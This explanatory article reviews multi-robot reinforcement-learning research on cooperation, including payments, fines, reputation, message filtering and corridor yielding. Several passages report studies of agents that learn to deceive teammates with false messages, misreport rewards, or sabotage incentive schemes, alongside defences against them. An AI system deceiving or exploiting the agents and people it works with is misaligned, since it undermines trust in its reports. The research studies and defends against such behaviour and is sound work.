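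In a small version of Cleanup, two LIO robots divided the work. One cleaned the river, and the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected almost as many apples as a pair trained centrally on the total reward, and more than a pair trained with inequity aversion. The fairness rewards in the previous section aimed to get every robot to do some of the cleaning, whereas payment allows one robot to specialise in it. Specialising is more efficient if travelling between the river and the apples takes time, but it is fair only if the payment makes up for the cleaner's work.

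The robot collecting apples also had to distinguish successful cleaning from failed attempts. Yang and colleagues tested it with scripted partners at several points during training. At first, it gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning tool and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses as well, probably because the partner it trained with had stopped missing and it had forgotten the difference. A robot that rewards others may therefore need to keep seeing occasional failures in order to recognise them.

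### When rewards change

A cap on payments may become too low if payoffs grow. LIO's maximum payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 3. If every payoff in that game became ten times as large, defecting would gain a robot 10, and LIO's payments would be too small to resolve what is otherwise the same dilemma.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* gives another example, MATE, in which robots exchange tokens of a fixed value x. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE makes cooperation the best choice only if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. These are 1 and 1/3 with the original payoffs, so a token worth 1 is enough, but if the payoffs were ten times as large, the token would have to be worth at least 10.

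A paper published in January 2026 proposes DRIVE, a method that bases the exchange between robots on their own rewards. When a step goes at least as well as a robot expected, it sends its reward for that step to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. Both then use the difference to adjust the rewards they learn from.

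In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a robot that repeatedly exploits its partner gets 0 at each step, while the partner gets −3. The partner's reply is −3 − 0 = −3. The exploiter adds this to its own reward, which becomes −3. The partner subtracts it from its own, which becomes −3 − (−3) = 0. The two robots have in effect swapped rewards:

| | Robot 2 cooperates | Robot 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
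| Robot 1 defects | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other robot does. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten also multiplies the differences between them by ten, so the method needs no new settings. The swap works whenever R > S and T > P, which is also true of the versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt in the first section.

The researchers tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four players, and Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE performed about as well as MATE, which did slightly better in Harvest. They then changed the rewards during training in four ways: a steady rise, a decline towards zero, a series of upward steps, and a wave. DRIVE maintained cooperation in the first three cases, but in the wave, cooperation dipped when rewards neared zero and then quickly recovered. LIO worked under all the changes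 in the four-player coin game but did markedly worse elsewhere. MATE handled only the steady rise in Harvest.

The paper gives worn sensors as one reason rewards might change, but each change in the tests affected every robot equally, whereas a worn sensor would affect only one. DRIVE can also penalise a robot that has done nothing wrong. Suppose a robot earns 10 by delivering a valuable parcel while its neighbour steadily earns 2, and neither affects the other. If only the first robot sends a message, the reply is 2 − 10 = −8, so the first robot learns from a reward of 2 and the neighbour from a reward of 10. The paper's theory avoids this problem by assuming that the robots are all alike. DRIVE also depends on honest reports, since a robot that lies about its average can impose an undeserved penalty.

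### Punishment has a price too

A robot can also discourage defection by fining robots that defect, but someone has to give up reward to enforce the fines. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a punishment of strength w, between 0 and 1, takes w·c points from the punisher and w·δ points from the offender. In the main experiments c and δ were equal, so the punisher lost 1 point for every point taken from an offender.

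Even small fines can make robots cooperate when several robots impose them. Suppose five robots can each put 1 point into a shared fund, which triples the points and divides them equally. A robot that contributes gets back 3/5 of its point, so it loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines it δ for not contributing, contributing is better when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In simulation, the robots needed somewhat larger fines. They cooperated fully with a δ of 0.3 or more at every punishment cost c tested, but with a δ of 0.2 only if c was no higher than 0.4.

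The punisher first has to identify an offence. Tang and colleagues train a network to predict which of another robot's actions would do the most harm to the punisher's own reward. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, and any action with an above-average probability counts as defection. The more harmful the action, the harsher the punishment. This method doesn't need a list of forbidden actions, but it equates wrongdoing with harm to the punisher, so a robot might punish a rival for fairly reaching a charger first.

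The method then considers whether punishment has been working. It divides time into periods and counts those in which punishment failed to reduce the other robot's defections. The probability of punishing the next offence is

1 − (share of past periods in which punishment failed).

If punishment failed in six of eight periods, the robot punishes only a quarter of later offences.

Tang and colleagues compared this with a version that punished every offence and with one that used an untrained network to identify offences. The four simulated games were the coin game, a snow-clearing game, a Stag Hunt and a berry-picking game. The scores are collective returns, which exclude the fines and the cost of imposing them.

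| Game | Adaptive punishment | Every offence punished | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.63 | 24.62 | 0.01 |
| Snow clearing | 119.62 | 119.46 | 31.80 |
| Stag Hunt | 18.96 | 18.96 | 0.01 |
| Berry picking | 439.28 | 438.76 | 60.65 |

Identifying offences correctly was essential, but adapting the probability of punishment made almost no difference. When all the robots are learning, they soon stop doing what gets them punished, so there is little left to punish whether or not the probability adapts. Adaptive punishment helps when the offender doesn't respond to being punished. Against scripted opponents that always defected, the adaptive robot gradually stopped wasting points on fines, while the non-adaptive robot kept fining them.

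The adaptive method's rules decide when the robots punish, so the robots did not have to learn that punishing was worthwhile. Tang and colleagues also tested several ordinary learning methods that had punishment as an optional action, and in most cases those robots failed to learn to use it effectively. Punishing helps the whole group but leaves the punisher worse off, so a selfish robot has a second opportunity to free ride by leaving enforcement to others. An owner who installs the adaptive method therefore accepts a loss for the group's benefit.

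### Answering in kind

Payments and fines require a way for one robot to change another's reward, which robots from different manufacturers may not have. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) raises this objection to LIO and similar methods. Its robots, called Reciprocators, respond through actions the game already allows.

A Reciprocator keeps a running balance for each other robot. The balance rises when the other robot's action improves the Reciprocator's expected return and falls when it harms it. The Reciprocator then receives an extra reward:

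current balance × effect of its own action on the other robot's expected return

Suppose the balance is −4 because the other robot has done harm. The Reciprocator earns (−4) × (−1) = 4 for an action that lowers that robot's expected return by 1, and −4 for an action that raises it by 1. Retaliating also moves the balance closer to zero, to −3. If the other robot had been helpful, the balance would be positive and the Reciprocator would earn extra reward by helping it in return.

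Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the two-player coin game. The Reciprocators cooperated with one another and taught purely selfish learners to behave in mutually beneficial ways. They don't need access to another robot's learning algorithm, but they must observe the whole game and every robot's reward. Physical robots that retaliate with ordinary actions, such as blocking a corridor, could also delay robots that had no part in the dispute.

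### What does a robot gain from a good name?

Payments, fines and retaliation all come from robots that have dealt with the offender or seen what it did. A reputation can also reach robots that have done neither, so a robot that blocks one neighbour gets worse treatment from others. In Geng and colleagues' calculations, described in the second section, this kept cooperation stable if others saw a robot's standing often enough and the robot gave enough weight to the future.

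Learners may still fail to use information about reputations. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which independent learners had access to a central record of reputations. In theory, this should have supported cooperation, but the learners settled into poor outcomes. For this reason, some researchers build reputation directly into the reward.

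The details determine who benefits. Suppose four robots clear snow, and each cleared pile adds 3 to every robot's reward but takes 4 from the robot that clears it, leaving that robot with −1 and each of the others with 3. Under a simple rule invented for this example, each robot multiplies the average reward of the other three by the share of those three that are in good standing, then adds the result to its own reward.

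| Other robots in good standing | Weight on their average reward | Reward for clearing a pile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 2 |

A robot clears snow willingly when all the others are in good standing and behaves selfishly when none are. But its reward does not include its own standing. Being in good standing helps a robot only indirectly, by adding 1/3 to the weight that each of the other robots uses, which may lead one of them to clear a pile. Everyone then gains 3 from that pile except the robot that clears it, and robots in bad standing gain as much as those in good standing. Under this rule, a robot's good standing is a shared benefit, and other robots can free ride on it. In a fleet of 100, one robot's good standing would change each weight by only 1/99.

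Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, link the reward to the robot's own reputation. Their simulated robots sit on a grid, and each plays a social dilemma with its four neighbours. The neighbours then judge its behaviour, and their judgements feed into a running score P between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). If r is what the robot earned from the game, it learns from

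β·r + P·(1 − β)·r

where β is the part of the reward that does not depend on reputation. Take β = 0.5, R = 1 and T = 1.5. A robot that defects against four cooperating neighbours earns 6, but if all of them have come to regard it as bad, it learns from a reward of 3. A cooperator in good standing earns 4 and keeps all of it. With these payoffs, a good name makes cooperation worthwhile whenever β is below R/T, or 2/3.

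However, multiplying by reputation has the opposite effect when rewards are negative. A robot that loses 4 learns from a reward of −4 if its reputation is good, but only −2 if its reputation is bad. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section, which are all zero or negative, a bad reputation would never hurt a robot and would usually help it. A designer would have to add a constant to all the payoffs before using this formula.

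The neighbours learn for themselves what counts as good, much as LIO robots learn how to reward others. They change their judgements and see how the other robot's response affects their own rewards. Ren and colleagues found that this supported cooperation in several kinds of dilemma, partly because cooperators formed clusters on the grid. A "good" robot in this system is one whose behaviour benefits its judges, which may not benefit the whole fleet.

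### What happens when nobody knows who is who

Reputation requires robots to recognise one another. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with both people and learning agents playing Cleanup. The 120 people played in groups of five and earned money for their points. Each group played seven rounds in which every player had a different colour and a display showed how much each had recently cleaned. It also played seven anonymous rounds, in which the other players looked identical and people could see only their own cleaning record.

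People cleaned much more when others could identify them, and their groups earned more as a result. Cooperation largely broke down in the anonymous rounds. Because those rounds hid both the players' identities and their cleaning records, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

The 120 learning agents in each condition showed the same pattern. Each agent learned from its individual reward minus a penalty:

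α · max(average cleaning − own cleaning, 0) + β · max(own cleaning − average cleaning, 0)

Here α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20. With typical values of 2.7 and 0.18, an agent whose cleaning score is 3 below the group average loses 8.1, while one 3 above it loses about 0.5. The formula resembles the inequity penalties in the previous section but compares work instead of earnings, so an agent that never cleans cannot avoid the penalty by leaving apples for the cleaners.

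For the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to the agents' information about who had cleaned, and the agents cleaned much less and earned less. This is weaker evidence than the human result, because the researchers had built in a concern for reputation and then obscured the information it relied on. Outside the formula, the agents also gained nothing from a good reputation, since the others had no built-in reason to treat them better for it. Hughes and colleagues say other mechanisms might explain the human behaviour equally well.

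In identifiable groups, both the people and the agents also took turns at cleaning rather than dividing the river into territories, and groups that took turns more consistently earned more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than territories. When a cleaner comes back to the apples, the others can see that the river will soon fill with pollution unless someone else goes. Learners that move at random almost never stay in separate territories long enough to find out that dividing the river would also work.

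Identical robots resemble the anonymous players unless they broadcast an identity or carry visible markings. They also need to agree on which behavior earns a good reputation. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents this knowledge. Such behavior is easy to specify in Cleanup, where cleaning always helps the group, but harder in a narrow corridor, where standing aside does not always help.

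## What happens when one robot ignores or abuses the incentives?

Incentives between robots work only if the robots respond to them and send them honestly, and an owner could program a robot to do neither. Nikkhoo and colleagues tested this in *PIMbot* with TurtleBot3s, small wheeled robots, in the Gazebo simulator. They started with LIO, the method in which robots learn how much reward to give one another, and made one robot in each team misbehave in one of four ways. The games were Escape Room, with two or four robots, and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They ran each test ten times.

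### Ignoring payments can help the group

The first kind of robot ignored every incentive it received but still gave incentives to others. It consistently earned more reward than its teammates, and in Escape Room the group also learned the best solution sooner.

| Escape Room | Episodes needed if all respond to payments | Episodes needed if one ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots, one needed at the lever | 20,000 | 12,500 |
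| Four robots, two needed at the lever | 14,000 | 10,500 |

One plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the selfish robot settled which robot would pull the lever. With ordinary LIO, either robot can end up at the lever, and both must work out what to do and whom to reward at the same time. A robot that ignores incentives has no reason to accept the loss of 1 for pulling the lever, so it heads for the door, and the only useful thing left for its partner to do is pull the lever.

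Two results fit this interpretation. When Yang and colleagues tested LIO with fixed roles, it approached the best total quickly, although they did not compare its speed with that of the ordinary version. The time saved in *PIMbot* was also smaller with four robots (25%) than with two (37.5%), perhaps because the other three still had to divide the work. But *PIMbot* does not report how much the episode counts varied between runs. Assigning one robot to the door in advance, with the payments unchanged, would test the interpretation directly. If that saved as much time, a fleet's owner could get the same benefit by assigning jobs, without making any robot selfish.

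Ignoring incentives did not help the group in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best total requires both robots to cooperate. The selfish robot reached the highest possible reward, 0, but a robot can get that only by defecting while its partner cooperates, which lowers the total. Yang and colleagues saw the same outcome when they paired a LIO robot with an ordinary learner that could not give incentives. The LIO robot gave its partner incentives to cooperate and then defected.

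That strategy was attractive partly because, in this game, the incentives the LIO robot gave were not deducted from its own reward. If it had to give its partner 1.5 out of its own reward, both would end up with −1.5. That is better than the −2 each gets from mutual defection, but worse than the −1 each gets from mutual cooperation.

### Worthless payments and missing workers

The second kind of robot gave every other robot a reward of 50 whatever it did, although the game itself gave a robot at most 10. The group sometimes escaped during the first 1,800 episodes, while the robots were still exploring, but then its success rate dropped sharply. Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that a reward of 50 far outweighs every other reward, so the robots stop learning.

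This is probably not the whole explanation, because adding the same amount to the reward for every action leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged. Episode length may matter too. In Yang and colleagues' version of the game, an episode ends when a robot leaves or after five steps. A robot that receives 50 at each step collects 250 by standing still for all five steps, but only 60 by leaving on the first. The robots may therefore have learned from the incentives to keep the game going.

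The other two kinds of robot withheld their work. One never moved, and the other learned to minimize its own reward, including by getting the others to reward it less. The group could cope only when it had a robot to spare.

| Robots in the team | Needed at the lever | Needed in total | Spare | Could the others still escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

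The success rate fell to zero when the team had no spare robot, but with one spare, the others still reached the best total. A team that needs M robots at the lever and one at the door can lose f robots and still succeed if it starts with at least M + 1 + f. An owner who wants one spare for a three-robot job therefore has to buy a third more robots. Spares only make up for missing work, and they don't protect against a robot that pays everyone 50 for doing nothing, because the spare gets that payment too.

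Training can also make robots less dependent on one another. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines one robot's power over another by how much it could harm the other by failing or turning hostile. Each robot's reward includes a penalty for being in others' power. An assembly line is efficient only while every member works, so a robot trained this way may choose a less productive plan that a single failure would disrupt less.

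### Learning to send false messages

A selfish robot can also exploit a team by sending it false information. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated agents on a grid. Each agent turned its observations into a string of numbers and shared it with nearby agents. In two tasks, six agents earned reward by entering cells that none of them had visited. In a third, 16 agents earned reward for each step spent at their own goals.

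Once a team had learned to maximise its total reward, the researchers replaced one member with an agent that learned only from its own reward, and kept the others' policies fixed. Each cell in the table lists the average return of a cooperative agent, followed by the return of the selfish one.

| Situation | Covering an area | Covering one side of a divided area | Reaching goals |
|---|---|---|---|
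| Cooperative team only | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Selfish agent that cannot send messages | 58.6 / 45.5 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 28.0 / 17.8 |
| Selfish agent that can send messages | 45.6 / 103.7 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 8.9 / 37.7 |
| After the team trains again | 60.8 / 32.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Access to the message channel more than doubled the selfish agent's return in every task. To find out what it was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct the sender's observations from its messages. The cooperative agents' messages were accurate, but the selfish agent's messages misrepresented what it had observed, including which cells it had covered. It was not directly rewarded for deceiving the others, but its false messages probably steered them away from cells it could then claim. When the agents were not competing for the same cells, access to the channel did not change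 its return.

The deceived teams also did worse than all-cooperative teams trained without any communication, which averaged 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4 in the three tasks. A team that suspects deception might therefore do better by switching off its messages, if it has also learned to work without them.

With further training, the cooperative agents recovered most of their losses, and the selfish agent ended up earning much less than a member of the original team had. However, the two sides took turns training, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left training them together for later work. The recovery also requires the team to keep learning, so robots whose policies are fixed after deployment would remain as easy to deceive as the team in the third row.

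Designers can instead train a team against an opponent that learns before deploying it. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained simulated cooperators against a free rider that was also learning. The researchers then trained a new free rider to exploit the finished team. Its advantage ratio, where 1 means no advantage, was about 1.2 to 1.5, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 when the cooperators had trained against opponents that did not adapt. Training against several learning opponents worked no better than training against one. In a separate test with six agents, a lone free rider did the most damage, because several free riders left one another less to take.

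### Limits, refusals and fines

LIO's cap on incentives in Escape Room, 2 per step, is built into the sender's own network, so a dishonest owner could remove it. An effective limit has to be built into the receiver or the system that delivers the incentives.

Such a system could cap gifts at a fixed budget per episode or deduct each gift from the giver's reward, the two limits used in Lupu and Precup's gifting experiments. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, robots can share only the reward they have just earned, so a robot that earned 10 cannot send 50.

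Such a rule can fail whether it caps incentives per step or per episode. If receivers in Escape Room accepted at most 2 per step, a robot rewarded for doing nothing could still collect 10 by standing still for five steps. Pulling the lever at once, with its partner leaving in the same step, would earn it only 2 − 1 = 1. With a cap of 2 per episode, the incentives could run out after the first step, and the robot would then lose 1 by pulling the lever, just as it would without incentives. Deducting incentives from the sender's own reward would discourage a selfish robot but not one whose owner wants to sabotage the group. Dividing up rewards has another weakness, because a robot with a negative reward passes part of its loss to the others.

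These are calculations, not test results. Nikkhoo and colleagues did not test a limit on the receiver's side, and they only proposed their own defences: robots could keep exploring independently of the payments, a central unit could manage all policies and payments, or designers could change tasks so that they need fewer robots. Competing owners might not accept a central unit. The review *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) suggests letting robots reject incentives from senders with a bad reputation, but this is also only a proposal.

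*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* analyses what would happen if robots broke the rules of DRIVE, a method in which they compare and adjust their rewards. DRIVE penalises a defector only after it has reported its reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector that doesn't report keeps its reward of 0, and its victim keeps −3. The paper argues that a robot that stays silent also loses the benefits of the exchange. But a defector in this game has no such benefits to lose, because reporting either lowers its reward or leaves it unchanged.

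If the defector does report, DRIVE uses the lowest reply, so one honest neighbour is enough to penalise it. This rule also means that a single dishonest neighbour can do great harm. Suppose a robot earns 4 and its honest neighbours average 4, so they reply with 0. If another neighbour falsely claims an average of −46, its reply is −50, and the robot learns from a reward of −46. The paper suggests random audits and other ways of combining replies, but leaves them for future work.

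In simulations reported in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025), learning agents came to report truthfully once the immediate penalty for misreporting was high enough. A smaller penalty was enough when the system allocated resources more accurately, because agents had less to gain by lying. A smaller penalty was also enough when the monitor tolerated larger discrepancies, because it made fewer false accusations. Such penalties require a monitor that can check the reports.

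### Checking messages and expelling robots

Robots can compare messages with what they already know and give suspicious ones less weight. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) tested such a filter on six simulated agents, one of which was uncooperative. In one setting, the filter raised the total return from 44.5 to 64.9 against a naive liar, close to the total of about 70 that an honest team earned. Against a better-informed liar, it raised the total only from 52.6 to 56.5, and the liar still earned almost twice as much as each honest agent. A cruder method based on the median helped against the naive liar but reduced an honest team's total to 50.9.

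Other checks use the radio signal that carries a message. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) had each robot estimate from the signal whether its neighbours were legitimate and account for its confidence in those estimates. They tested this in simulated platoons of cars with some spoofed vehicles. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) took a similar approach and included experiments on physical robots. Signal checks can expose messages that an attacker has inserted, or one transmitter posing as several robots, but they would not expose a genuine robot that sends worthless payments over its own radio.

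A group can also make honesty a condition of taking part. In one earlier defence, robots paid a deposit in digital tokens to submit a sensor reading and earned tokens if it was close enough to the group's estimate. Robots could get around this kind of rule by submitting slightly false data. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots that did this consistently earned more tokens than honest ones, especially when there were three or more cheats. Once the cheats held most of the tokens, they could have manipulated the result together.

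In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), robots could instead vote one another out. The robots estimated what share of a floor was white (the true figure was 25%) and recorded their estimates on a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can alter. Each voting robot regularly listed the members it suspected, and the system removed any robot that appeared on at least half the lists. Newcomers had to contribute a minimum number of valid estimates before they could vote.

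In the hardest simulated test, dishonest robots kept joining a group of 12 honest ones, and two more arrived for every robot removed. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they helped expel the honest robots and eventually made up the whole group. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates, the dishonest robots' share still reached 80%, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped adding them. Requiring ten estimates also reduced, but did not eliminate, mistaken expulsions of honest robots.

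Zakir and colleagues repeated this test with eight physical robots, once for each combination of probation length and type of dishonest robot. The number of robots changed much as it had in simulation. But these robots did not learn by reinforcement or pay one another, and each could measure part of the floor for itself. To vote out a robot for dishonest payments, the others would also need to know which payments the recipients had earned.

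## Can robots learn when to give way in narrow passages?

When two robots meet in a one-lane corridor, one has to wait or back out, and they may have only seconds to decide which one. Payments and reputations suit robots that deal with one another repeatedly, but robots in a corridor may never meet again. He et al. therefore trained robots to choose, for each encounter, how much weight to give the other robot's reward. They tested this mostly in simulation, then on eight small physical robots. Other researchers use auctions or short joint plans, and their results suggest that robots with one owner often need a rule about who goes first more than they need altruism.

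### Why identical robots get stuck

Large fleets often run copies of a single neural network. Engineers can train it on every robot's experience and then add robots without further training. But as in the first section, identical robots facing each other tend to mirror each other's moves. They may block each other or enter livelock, where both repeatedly back out, find the corridor clear and advance again. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) describes trained policies that make robots step back and forth between the same two positions.

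Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor need to decide which one gives way and keep to that decision for the whole encounter. Choosing at random at every step rarely works. Suppose each robot advances or retreats with equal probability, and leaving the corridor takes five steps. One robot then has to retreat five times in a row while the other advances each time, and the chance of that is 2 × (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 512.

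In their survey *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) call such encounters social mini-games. Every route one robot would prefer conflicts for some time with every route the other would prefer, so a doorway doesn't qualify if one robot has an equally good second door. These games usually involve two to four robots, which collide or get stuck unless at least one changes its plan.

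Giving way is difficult partly because several outcomes are equally good. Two robots can pass through a corridor in two orders, four robots in 24 and eight in 40,320, and all of them have to settle on the same order. Alghamdi and Park solve this without learning or communication. Each of their simulated robots compares the others' movements with what it would expect under each order, then shifts its preference towards the order the others seem to favour. When two robots started with equally strong but opposite preferences, each went first about half the time. The method requires every robot to know where the others are going. It also becomes slow in larger groups, so each robot considers only the few others it is most likely to conflict with.

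### How SYLPH chooses who yields

He and colleagues call their method SYLPH. Each robot first picks a partner, the robot whose route conflicts most with its own. SYLPH finds every robot's shortest path and looks for cells that two paths cross in different directions. If a cell is a steps away for one robot and b steps away for the other, it adds this to the pair's conflict score:

0.95ᵃ + 0.95ᵇ

A cell that is 4 steps from one robot and 6 from the other adds 1.55, while one that is 20 and 30 steps away adds only 0.57. Robots that drive through a corridor in the same direction add nothing. The formula doesn't account for whether the robots would reach the cell at the same time, so it can count conflicts that would never happen. A robot keeps its partner until their paths no longer conflict, though the partner may have picked a third robot.

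The robot then chooses one of five SVO angles between 0° (selfish) and 45° (equal weight). A second policy chooses its next move, taking the angle into account. Each policy has its own reward:

- for the angle: own reward + partner's reward, divided by a constant;
- for the move: cos φ·own + sin φ·partner's.

The first reward favours angles that help the pair as a whole. The second is the SVO formula from the third section, applied to the partner alone. Training also encourages robots to keep their angles steady during serious conflicts. Each robot receives the angles of its partner and its partner's partner.

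Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each loses 0.3 points for each step away from its goal, 2 for a collision and 1 for each robot it blocks. Robot 1 would lose 6 steps (1.8 points) by backing into the nearest recess and returning, and robot 2 would lose 10 (3 points). If neither yields, each blocks the other and loses 1 point per step, so after two steps robot 1 has lost more than it would have by yielding at once. But robot 1 does best if robot 2 yields, so the encounter resembles the game of Chicken.

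The table shows robot 1's weighted reward, counting only the cost of the detour:

| Robot 1's angle | Robot 1 yields | Robot 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.80 | 0 |
| 20° | −1.69 | −1.03 |
| 45° | −1.27 | −2.12 |

Robot 1 does better by yielding once its angle φ exceeds about 31°, where tan φ = 1.8/3. Robot 2 would need an angle above 59°, which SYLPH doesn't allow. The pair loses 1.8 if robot 1 yields and 3 if robot 2 does, so the reward for the angle is higher when robot 1 has a large angle.

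If both robots would lose the same reward by detouring, no angle below 45° makes yielding the better choice for either, and at 45° both choices are equally good. The angles can still distinguish the robots, so two copies of a network can choose different moves when they receive different angles. Because the angles are fairly steady, one robot can keep backing out while the other keeps advancing. The angles probably first differ by chance, since the network gives each angle a probability and two robots may draw different ones.

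SYLPH also uses the angles when two robots' moves would collide. It checks the robots in order, starting with the largest angle, and makes those with conflicting moves stay where they are. A stopped robot may now be in another's way, so the check continues until no moves conflict. During training, only the robot with the larger angle loses the 2 points for a collision, which teaches it to keep out of the other's way. If the angles are equal, the published rule penalises neither robot. This could happen often, because two robots picking at random from five angles would match a fifth of the time.

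He and colleagues use the pair's reward to update the policy for moves and the weighted reward to update the policy for angles, the reverse of what one would expect. They argue that this teaches robots to accept short-term losses for their partner. But the design weakens that explanation, because some of the improvement may come from training on a reward that two robots share, whatever angles they choose.

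They also try to prove that a larger angle never raises the weighted reward when all rewards are zero or negative, which would mean that robots without conflicts will choose to be selfish. The proof fails when the partner loses much less than the robot does. For example, if a robot receives −0.3 because it is still travelling and its partner receives 0 because it has reached its goal, the robot's weighted reward is −0.3 at 0° but −0.21 at 45°. The robot can therefore raise its weighted reward by choosing a more altruistic angle, even though this helps no one.

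### How much of the improvement comes from altruism?

He and colleagues first trained pairs of simulated robots in a one-lane corridor, with each robot starting at the other's goal. In 80% of episodes, the corridor had two recesses where a robot could pull in. In the rest, it was shaped like a capital I, with room to step aside only at the ends. Both robots reached their goals with SYLPH, compared with an average of about 1.7 robots with a modified version of PRIMAL, the path-finding method from the first section.

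He and colleagues conclude that this baseline got both robots through the corridor with recesses but only one through the I-shaped corridor. Those results would average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so the baseline must have done slightly worse than they describe in at least one corridor.

They then tested eight robots on larger maps, adding the parts of SYLPH to the baseline one at a time. The table shows how much shorter the average episode was than the baseline's after each addition.

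| Parts added so far | Random obstacles | Rooms | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network design | 14% | 5% | 16% |
| Network and SVO | 30% | 16% | 43% |
| Network, SVO and tie-breaking | 39% | 33% | 59% |

In mazes, the SVO step accounted for about 27 of the 59 percentage points, and the network and tie-breaking for about 16 each. In rooms, tie-breaking contributed more (17 points) than SVO (11 points). These figures don't isolate the effect of the angles, because the SVO step also added partner selection, communication between robots and the new training rule, and tie-breaking relies on the angles to decide which robot gets the penalty.

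Robots blocked others far less often after the SVO step, which is the clearest sign that it changed how they treat one another. In mazes, they blocked others 27.2 times per episode with the baseline, 14.5 times with the new network, 1.7 times after the SVO step and 0.5 times with tie-breaking. On average, the baseline already got 7.4 of the eight robots to their goals, compared with almost all eight for SYLPH. But one stuck robot makes an episode run to its limit of 256 steps, so much of the time saved may come from avoiding these failures rather than from faster journeys.

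To test whether the choice of angle mattered, the researchers also trained robots with random angles. When the angles changed at every step, the robots failed to learn a useful policy. Training worked when each robot kept its random angle for a whole episode or until it changed partner. In tests on 200 examples of each kind of map, these policies did only slightly worse than SYLPH, which learns its angles, on maps with random obstacles or rooms, but clearly worse in mazes. The differences on all three kinds of map were too consistent to be due to chance. On the easier maps, it was nearly enough for robots to differ from one another in a stable way. Choosing the right angle mattered most in mazes, where long corridors make the effects of a wrong choice worse.

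SYLPH also did better than two other learned planners, SCRIMP and DCC, but a conventional planner called LNS2 clearly outperformed every other method tested. LNS2 plans for all the robots together. It starts with paths that may collide, then repeatedly replans the paths of small groups of robots until no collisions remain. In mazes with 32 robots, LNS2 took 0.03 seconds and SYLPH took 5.9 seconds, though part of that gap comes from the different programming languages in which they were written.

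Planners with access to the whole map can treat a corridor as a special case. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of path-finding methods, describes how some of them detect two robots entering from opposite ends. Delaying one robot by a single step would only move the collision to another cell, so these planners add one rule that excludes all versions of the conflict.

The usual argument for learned planners is that each robot can decide for itself from local information. SYLPH loses much of this advantage because choosing partners requires knowing every robot's position and goal.

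### Eight physical robots

He and colleagues ran the policy on eight physical robots without further training. The robots measured about 23 by 20 centimetres and had wheels that let them move sideways as well as forwards. Each cell of the map was a 30-centimetre square. A camera-based motion-capture system supplied the robots' exact positions. The walls existed only in the software, because real ones could have hidden the robots from the cameras.

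SYLPH assumes that all robots complete each move at the same moment, which real robots can't do reliably. If one robot is supposed to enter a cell as another leaves it, a slight delay could cause a collision. An added execution layer, a central program, therefore records which robot must use each cell first and sends a robot its next move only after every move that must come before it is complete. This can slow the robots down, but it stops small errors from disrupting the whole plan.

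The robots reached their goals without colliding on three maps, one with random obstacles, one with rooms and one with a maze. The test showed that physical robots can carry out SYLPH's decisions when a central program coordinates the timing. It didn't include a selfish policy for comparison, so the evidence that the angles help comes only from simulation.

### Auctioning the right of way

The robots in these experiments are selfish only in a limited sense. He and colleagues describe PRIMAL's robots as self-interested, but Chandra and colleagues class PRIMAL in their survey as fully cooperative, a category for robots that share the same objective and planning method. A robot from another company may have an urgent delivery and no reason to adopt an altruistic angle.

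Chandra, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Social Navigation with Non-Cooperative Robots via Bi-Level Optimization*, designed a method for robots that are self-interested in this stronger sense. Each robot has a private value for getting through early and submits a bid. The robots go in order of their bids, highest first. A conventional planner then finds each robot a good path that respects the order.

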